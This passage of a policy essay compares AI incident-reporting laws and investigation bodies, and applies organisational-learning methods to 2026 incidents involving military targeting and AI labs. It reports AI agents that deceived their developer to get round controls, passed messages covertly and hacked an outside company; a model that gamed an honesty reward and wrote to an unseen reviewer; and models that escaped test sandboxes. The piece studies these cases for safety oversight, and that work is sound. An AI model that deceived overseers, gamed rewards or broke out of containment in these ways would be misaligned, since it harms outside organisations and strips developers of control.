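| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act, Article 73 |
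|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report | Death or injury from a loss of control or stolen weights, catastrophic harm, or dangerous deception of the developer | Broadly the same events | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, major disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for major disruption of critical infrastructure |
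| Who receives it | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The national market surveillance authority |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Set by each member state |

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and broadly follows the California and New York laws. Its main addition is that large frontier developers must undergo a yearly independent audit from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes this in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) as the first such requirement in any state. An auditor might notice a company's poor logging before anyone needs the logs to investigate an incident.

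The EU has postponed the high-risk rules on which Article 73 depends. They now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and in August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 73 also bars a provider from altering the system before telling the authorities, if the change could affect a later evaluation of what caused the incident. The American laws would do well to copy this rule.

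The Hugging Face attack probably would not count as a critical safety incident in California. Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below the billion dollars that the law treats as catastrophic. The best argument for requiring a report is that the agents deceived OpenAI to get round its controls, but the state would also have to show that this materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. Whitford (2026) pointed out in August, in *Autonomous hacks show gap in US frontier AI risk response*, that serious incidents in testing and training can fall short of imminent catastrophe. A law could close this gap by making unauthorised access to another organisation's computers reportable, whether or not anyone is hurt.

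A short deadline is also less strict than it looks if it runs only from when the company notices the incident. At least a week passed between the agents' first misbehaviour and when OpenAI realised its own models had carried out the hack, according to The Decoder, and Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI. The fines are small too. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large frontier developer, which has $500 million in revenue.

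In the EU, providers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office. Under the accompanying code of practice, they have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Ezell and colleagues quote a draft of the code that also calls for a root cause analysis. It is less clear how the duty applies to models that a company has never released, such as those behind most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack.

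None of these laws would have required a report on Minab. The AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and California's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out lawful activity by the federal government. Older laws may cover the hospital case better. US hospitals must already notify the Food and Drug Administration and the manufacturer within 10 working days when a medical device may have caused a death, whether or not the device contains AI.

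### Evaluators inside the companies

In autumn 2026 the leading developers began letting outsiders work in their offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) links this to an accord with the White House in which companies promised to work with external auditors or evaluators. Anthropic gave six METR employees desks, company equipment and nearly the same access as staff, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it for money or operations.

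Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, emphasises that Anthropic can no longer veto METR's reports, though it can still require redactions. METR's October assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research included a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed.

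In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced four assessors with narrower tasks: Apollo Research, Transluce, METR and Goodfire. Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. It says in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that it secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of whether OpenAI's own alignment tests detect behaviour such as deception.

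Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of Sam Altman's September promise to give evaluators the same access as employees. Based on the announced terms, this criticism is right, because an outside evaluator with a fixed scope may not be able to follow a problem from one team to another as an employee can.

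Embedded evaluators already work inside the company, so unlike crash investigators, they may notice a problem before it causes harm. But they need the company's invitation, and reviewing its tests for six weeks does not give them the power to take custody of its logs after a break-in. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such work may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings barely influence the company's decisions.

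### Does AI need its own investigation board?

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist, proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board in 2017. The closest the United States has come is the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the Department of Homeland Security set up in 2022. Its members worked part-time and could not compel anyone to testify, but in 2024 the board still found that a series of avoidable errors at Microsoft had let Chinese hackers read US officials' email. Because the board existed at the department's discretion, the department was able to dismiss its members in January 2025, while they were reviewing another Chinese hacking campaign.

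Congress can also question companies itself. In September Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about the Hugging Face attack for a planned subcommittee inquiry and asked for answers by 1 October, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. A committee can demand documents, but it is poorly equipped to rerun a model or read millions of words of transcripts.

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* reports that the three main bills on frontier AI would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department. The SAFE AI Act would also put government evaluators inside companies. An office that both approved models and investigated their failures would sometimes have to find fault with its own approvals. Congress made the NTSB independent of the Department of Transportation in 1975 to avoid that conflict.

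A serious argument against a new body is that AI failures have less in common than plane crashes do. The patient's death in the alarm case mostly concerns how hospitals test safety equipment, which medical regulators understand better than AI specialists do. The NTSB already investigates crashes of self-driving cars, and an inquiry into Minab needs people who know how targeting works. A single AI board would have to learn all these fields or borrow people from them.

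A new board would also have to choose which of many incidents to investigate. OpenAI alone has admitted to more than 80 losses of control during testing. The board would compete for the same few experts. Congress might take years to create it, whereas OpenAI gave outside researchers access within weeks of the attack. And if the board copied aviation's no-blame rule without a second, public inquiry, victims could find it harder to prove their case.

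These objections are convincing against a board that investigates every failure involving AI, but much weaker against a small one that investigates when a developer's own testing or internal use of AI seriously harms outsiders. No existing agency has that job. The board could lend technical staff to other investigators the rest of the time. Money is probably not the main obstacle, since METR raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, about half of what the NTSB spends in a year. The board would need legal powers that METR lacks, especially the power to enter without an invitation and to decide what to ask. Meanwhile, Congress could require developers to preserve the model and its logs after a serious incident, without creating a new board.

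## How do organisations learn from such failures, and do they?

An investigation helps prevent further failures only if the organisation acts on it. Even industries with long experience of accidents struggle to do this. The Energy Institute's *Reporting, investigating and learning from incidents, accidents and events* (2026) notes that international regulators doubt organisations' ability to learn and want analyses that uncover underlying causes. The US military and the AI companies have all described changes since the failures of 2026, but changes are harder to make than to announce, and it is harder still to show that they reduced harm.

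### Correcting an error or questioning the aim

Chris Argyris and Donald Schön argue in *Organizational Learning II* (1996) that an organisation has learned something only when its practice changes, so it can know less than its members do. The analyst's 2019 note about the Minab school never changed the target database, so by this standard the military had not learned what the analyst knew.

Argyris and Schön distinguish two kinds of learning. In single-loop learning, an organisation changes its methods or assumptions but keeps the values by which it judges success. In double-loop learning, it changes those values too. The hospital in the alarm case brought in AI agents to reduce false alarms. Shortening the delay and testing all the settings together would be single-loop learning, however thorough the tests are. Deciding to accept more false alarms rather than risk a single late alarm would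 be double-loop learning.

Argyris (1982) compares single-loop learning to a thermostat that follows its setting, and double-loop learning to one that questions the setting. Single-loop learning is often enough, and it is much easier. Organisations will probably correct an error if they can do so without questioning their objectives or anyone's competence. They find it much harder to correct one when doing so would get a department into trouble.

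An organisation can also learn the wrong lesson. Argyris and Schön use James March's term "superstitious learning" for cases such as managers crediting a new policy with a rise in profits that a better market caused.

### How CAST works

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed a method for analysing accidents called CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory). It treats safety as a problem of control. A controller is any person, program or organisation that gives commands based on a picture of the current situation, and feedback keeps that picture accurate. If the picture is wrong, an accident can happen even if every component works as designed.

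Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, uses the example of a 2014 explosion at Shell's Moerdijk chemical plant in the Netherlands. Operators restarting a reactor thought it was warming too slowly, so they added heat. Their instruments didn't show how fast the temperature was rising. Everyone also believed the liquid they were heating could not react with the catalyst. That had been true of the original catalyst, but its composition had changed over the years and nobody had tested it again. As the pressure rose, a protective system closed the gas outlet to keep liquid out of the flare, as designed, which trapped the gas inside.

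Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World* (2012) sets out nine steps, which can be condensed to six:

1. Define the hazard, meaning a dangerous state of the whole system, and the rule that would prevent it.
2. Map the control structure, from the equipment up to managers and regulators, with the commands and feedback that connect them.
3. List the events that led to the loss.
4. For each controller, establish its safety duties, what it did, what it believed, and why that seemed reasonable at the time.
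5. Look for problems across the whole structure, such as poor communication or safeguards that weakened over the years.
6. Recommend changes to the structure.

According to Joel Parker Henderson's online summary, the later *CAST Handbook* adds that each recommendation should have someone responsible for it and that the organisation should check whether it worked.

### What CAST would look for at Minab

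The hazard at Minab was that US forces might strike a site whose use had changed since anyone last checked it. Under a rule to prevent this, nobody would approve a fixed target until someone had confirmed its current use. The table applies CAST to the published reporting. Entries marked "inferred" are guesses that the military's unpublished inquiry could confirm or refute.

| Controller | Safety duty | Mistaken belief or data | Missing feedback |
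|---|---|---|---|
| Keeper of the database entry | Keep it current | The site was still a naval facility | The 2019 note was in an unconnected tool |
| Central Command's targeting staff | Check old entries against newer images | Inferred: someone else, or Maven, had checked | Maven reportedly raised no warning |
| Maven | Disputed | The old military label | Inferred: no access to the 2019 note |
| Commanders | Approve only verified targets | Inferred: few old entries would be wrong | Inferred: no figures on how often they were |
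| Pentagon leaders | Keep enough staff to do the checks | Inferred: the checks would survive staff cuts | Inferred: no report on which checks had stopped |

Three changes could address these gaps. Database entries could expire, and a named officer would then have to recheck them before anyone could add them to a strike list. Any intelligence tool could automatically send notes about an entry to whoever maintains it. Commanders could receive regular figures on how many rechecked entries were wrong.

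A search for a culprit can leave the conditions behind a failure unchanged. Albergotti asked whether people or AI were to blame and concluded that it was the people who analyse satellite photos. Even if that is right, replacing those analysts would leave their successors with the same unconnected tool. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) also calls it too narrow to ask whether an AI system misidentified the school. It argues that AI can amplify existing failures by changing the conditions in which people exercise judgement.

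Investigators using CAST would ask why commanders thought it reasonable to bypass warnings about old intelligence, as they reportedly did, and the answer might help prevent a repeat. But the investigation wouldn't determine whether the commanders were reckless, so the families would still need another forum. The evidence for CAST is also limited. Leveson says scientific evaluations of these tools are only beginning, and the main comparison in the 2026 article tests a related method for predicting accidents.

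### Does just culture protect the people at the top?

A "just culture" is meant to encourage people to report mistakes without excusing everything they do. *The Development of a Just Culture in the HSE* (Hughes, 2022), a paper from Ireland's health service, cites a definition that makes organisations accountable for the systems they design and employees accountable for their choices. *Just culture*, guidance from the CMPA, a Canadian doctors' association, distinguishes human error, at-risk behaviour and reckless behaviour. Managers typically console someone who made an honest error, coach someone who slipped into a risky habit, and discipline someone who knowingly ignored a serious danger.

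In the warehouse case, an analyst who misread the date on the image made an honest error. An analyst who had stopped checking dates because nobody else on the shift checked them needs coaching, and the rest of the shift probably does too. An analyst who saw a warning about families in the building and forwarded the target anyway was reckless.

Critics object that this arrangement shields senior decision-makers. The three categories best fit a single act by someone close to the accident. A decision to cut staff looks like policy, and any harm comes months later through other people's mistakes. Senior people may also control the process that judges everyone else. MiP, a British union for health managers, recalls that managers at the Countess of Chester Hospital failed to respond to doctors' concerns about unexplained deaths of babies. The health service ombudsman blamed a "defensive culture"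 that put reputation before patient safety. Managers like these would be unlikely to judge their own inaction fairly.

The objection is a good reason to change who judges, but the categories can apply to anyone. An investigator could ask what risks an official knew about when cutting the Pentagon's civilian-protection staff, just as they would ask an analyst about a skipped check. The investigator would need to be independent of that official.

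### What would it mean for an agent to learn?

An AI agent can be a controller in a CAST analysis. Investigators applying CAST to Anthropic's incidents would ask why signs that the systems were real did not change Claude's behaviour, and why no person received an alert.

Just culture fits AI agents less well, because a company can retrain or withdraw an agent but cannot discipline it. Its categories may still help the company choose a repair. An agent that had the wrong information needs better information, while one that recognised a harm and carried on may need retraining or withdrawal. Retraining can change every future copy at once, but withdrawing a model does less if its replacement goes through the same flawed training.

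Retraining can also teach an agent to hide a problem, much as harsh punishment teaches employees to hide mistakes. Anthropic tries to avoid training on its models' written reasoning for this reason, but in spring 2026 it discovered that it had accidentally done so in some training runs.

Cranefield and Oren note that people who expect to be called to account pay more attention to irrelevant factors and take fewer risks. They argue that rational software agents should not have this problem, but one of Anthropic's training runs suggests otherwise. In February the company discarded three days of training for Mythos Preview after the model began addressing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model was also adding excessive caveats to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. A company therefore needs to test a retrained agent in situations that look different from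 its training.

### What the US military did with earlier warnings

After the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, the military should have known how to prevent most of what went wrong at Minab. The CIA's director, George Tenet, told Congress that summer that the databases used to check targets had the wrong location for the embassy, and that no later review had caught the mistake. An intelligence officer had questioned the target before the strike, but it went ahead. Agencies promised to update the lists of protected sites faster, and in 2000 the CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others. Nearly 27 years after the embassy bombing, US forces again struck a building because the database was wrong about who occupied it, and an analyst's doubts had not reached the people choosing targets.

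The military also had an earlier lesson about automation during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when a US Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed its two crew members. Ten days later another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. By most accounts, crews were by then keeping their launchers on standby as a precaution. But the system was still in automatic mode, so it fired when a commander responding to a false missile track ordered the launchers made ready.

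A Pentagon advisory panel, the Defense Science Board, later found that crews had learned to trust the Patriot's software, and recommended giving operators more control. It also found that the system had trouble identifying friendly aircraft in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed the problem. The panel's warning also applied to the staff who reportedly trusted Maven too much in 2026, though Maven is a very different system.

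Congress's auditors had also warned about the target database by 2020, but the problem was older. The Decoder reports that some target data for Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the original Maven project, said that targeting had declined as a career while the military focused on counterterrorism, and that by 2017 it was hard to find people to do it. Better software alone would not have been enough, because someone had to keep the entries current.

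The military came closest to double-loop learning with its work on civilian harm. In a 2019 law, Congress ordered the Pentagon to reduce civilian casualties. The United States called the Kabul drone strike of August 2021, which killed seven children, a "tragic mistake", according to Lawfare. The following year, the Pentagon launched a civilian-harm plan that made protecting civilians part of how commanders planned operations. *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel, 2026) reports that the plan's teams helped commanders confirm that targets were military, compile no-strike lists and choose smaller weapons.

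Allam (2026) reports in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025, as Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made "lethality" a priority. Some commands then paid for similar work out of their own budgets. Central Command had one person left doing this work when the war began. Current and former officials told Allam that the plan would almost certainly have reduced civilian casualties over the past year. They knew the work well, but the Pentagon scrapped the plan before it was fully in place, so there is little evidence to test their claim.

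### What Central Command changed after Minab

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which relays a Bloomberg report from September. The system can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts work out whether a building is military or civilian. Staff also use more publicly available information about civilian activity and follow stricter procedures for rechecking planned targets before a strike.

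These changes address the failure at Minab directly, since the school had a website and a painted playground. But Maven still cannot correct the official database. If it flags an old entry and an analyst removes that site from one strike list, the site could end up on another list unless somebody updates the database.

Using AI to verify AI-assisted target lists may also make staff trust the lists more. Some reportedly relied too heavily on Maven before the strike, and a message that the AI had found no inconsistencies could give them another reason not to check the lists themselves. The stricter human review should help if reviewers have time to do it.

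The military appears to have made real changes, though that rests on a press report, and nobody has shown publicly that the changes reduce harm. In 2024 Pentagon data cited by Air Force Times, Maven correctly identified about 60% of objects, compared with 84% for human analysts. Those figures are too old to describe the current system, and recognising an object is different from knowing how people use a building. A comparable test of the new checks would use old entries for buildings whose current use is already known, and count how many errors Maven and the reviewers catch.

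A year without another such strike would be weaker evidence that the new software works, because US forces might just have attacked fewer places. Crediting the software would then be superstitious learning, in which an organisation attributes a result to the wrong cause.

All the reported changes are single-loop, because they aim to make fast targeting more accurate without questioning its speed. Defense One (2026) argued in March that the speed of targeting had overwhelmed US Central Command's ability to verify targets. That month, the command's head, Admiral Brad Cooper, praised AI tools for cutting tasks from hours or days to seconds, DefenseScoop reported. The Pentagon also made Maven a permanent programme in March, while it was still investigating the strike.

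Brian Hudson's commentary *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) points out that no rule requires a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm. Such a rule would put these steps ahead of speed. Stopping every strike could endanger troops who are under attack, but a narrower rule could suspend only pre-planned strikes on sites with old entries. Suspending such strikes would have had little downside at Minab, since the United States and Israel had chosen when to start the war.

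### What the AI companies changed

OpenAI's first repair failed within days, when agents in the restarted tests found another way to exchange messages and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI has since said it strengthened its safeguards. In October, outside researchers found several new weaknesses in its monitoring, so the work was unfinished, but OpenAI was letting people test it.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence in its cybersecurity tests, namely the correct setup of the test environment.

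| Change at Anthropic | Status on 31 August | Evidence that it reduces harm |
|---|---|---|
| Software that blocks escape attempts and alerts a person | In use for internal cybersecurity tests | Not yet shown |
| Stronger isolation for the riskiest tests | In place, with staff still looking for weaknesses | Not yet shown |
| Limits phrased as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet" | In use, and requested of outside testers | Some, from later replays |
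| Manual review of high-risk training tasks | Under way, with some tasks still paused | Not yet shown |
| Repair of flawed training tasks | Began before the July disclosures | Indirect |

The best-supported change, and one of the simplest, is to tell the model that access is not permitted. In Anthropic's later replays, such a notice made Opus 4.7 much less likely to act against a real company. Reminders worked less reliably on Mythos 5, so clear instructions cannot replace isolation.

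Anthropic asks outside testers to monitor a model's reasoning as well as its actions and network traffic, but this recommendation may also need revising. In a later Anthropic test, a monitor flagged far fewer of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's explanations. Testers might do better to run two monitors, one that sees only the actions and one that also reads the reasoning.

Anthropic began the work on training tasks in April, when it froze changes to them for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the tasks for problems such as rewarding cheating or being impossible to complete, and repaired them before using them again. Some flawed tasks stayed in use longer because human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

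Anthropic trained a model on 80 sets of tasks that allowed cheating, to see what such flaws can do. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked outside systems, while the released models did not behave as badly. This is good evidence that flawed tasks can cause dangerous behaviour, but it doesn't show how much harm the repairs prevented. Released Claude models had broken into real systems despite earlier efforts to screen out such tasks.

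Much of the security work Anthropic describes predates the July disclosures, so it can't have been a response to them. In April the company put security ahead of other work and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. This was a real but temporary change of priorities, and Anthropic concedes that the effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties, where the incidents happened.

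The newer models did less harm than Mythos 5 in simulated tests but more than some older models, so their results do not settle the matter either. Anthropic left exercises on impossible tasks out of Mythos 5 because staff found the model more usable without them. Restoring those exercises would be single-loop learning, while a double-loop change would let a small decline in safety tests block a model that staff find more useful.

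Anthropic says pacing its own work means putting safety ahead of speed when the two conflict. Argyris and Schön call a stated principle like this an "espoused theory", as distinct from the "theory-in-use" that an observer would infer from an organisation's actions. The choice of Mythos 5 is evidence about the theory-in-use, as is each later release that staff want to ship despite a worse safety result.
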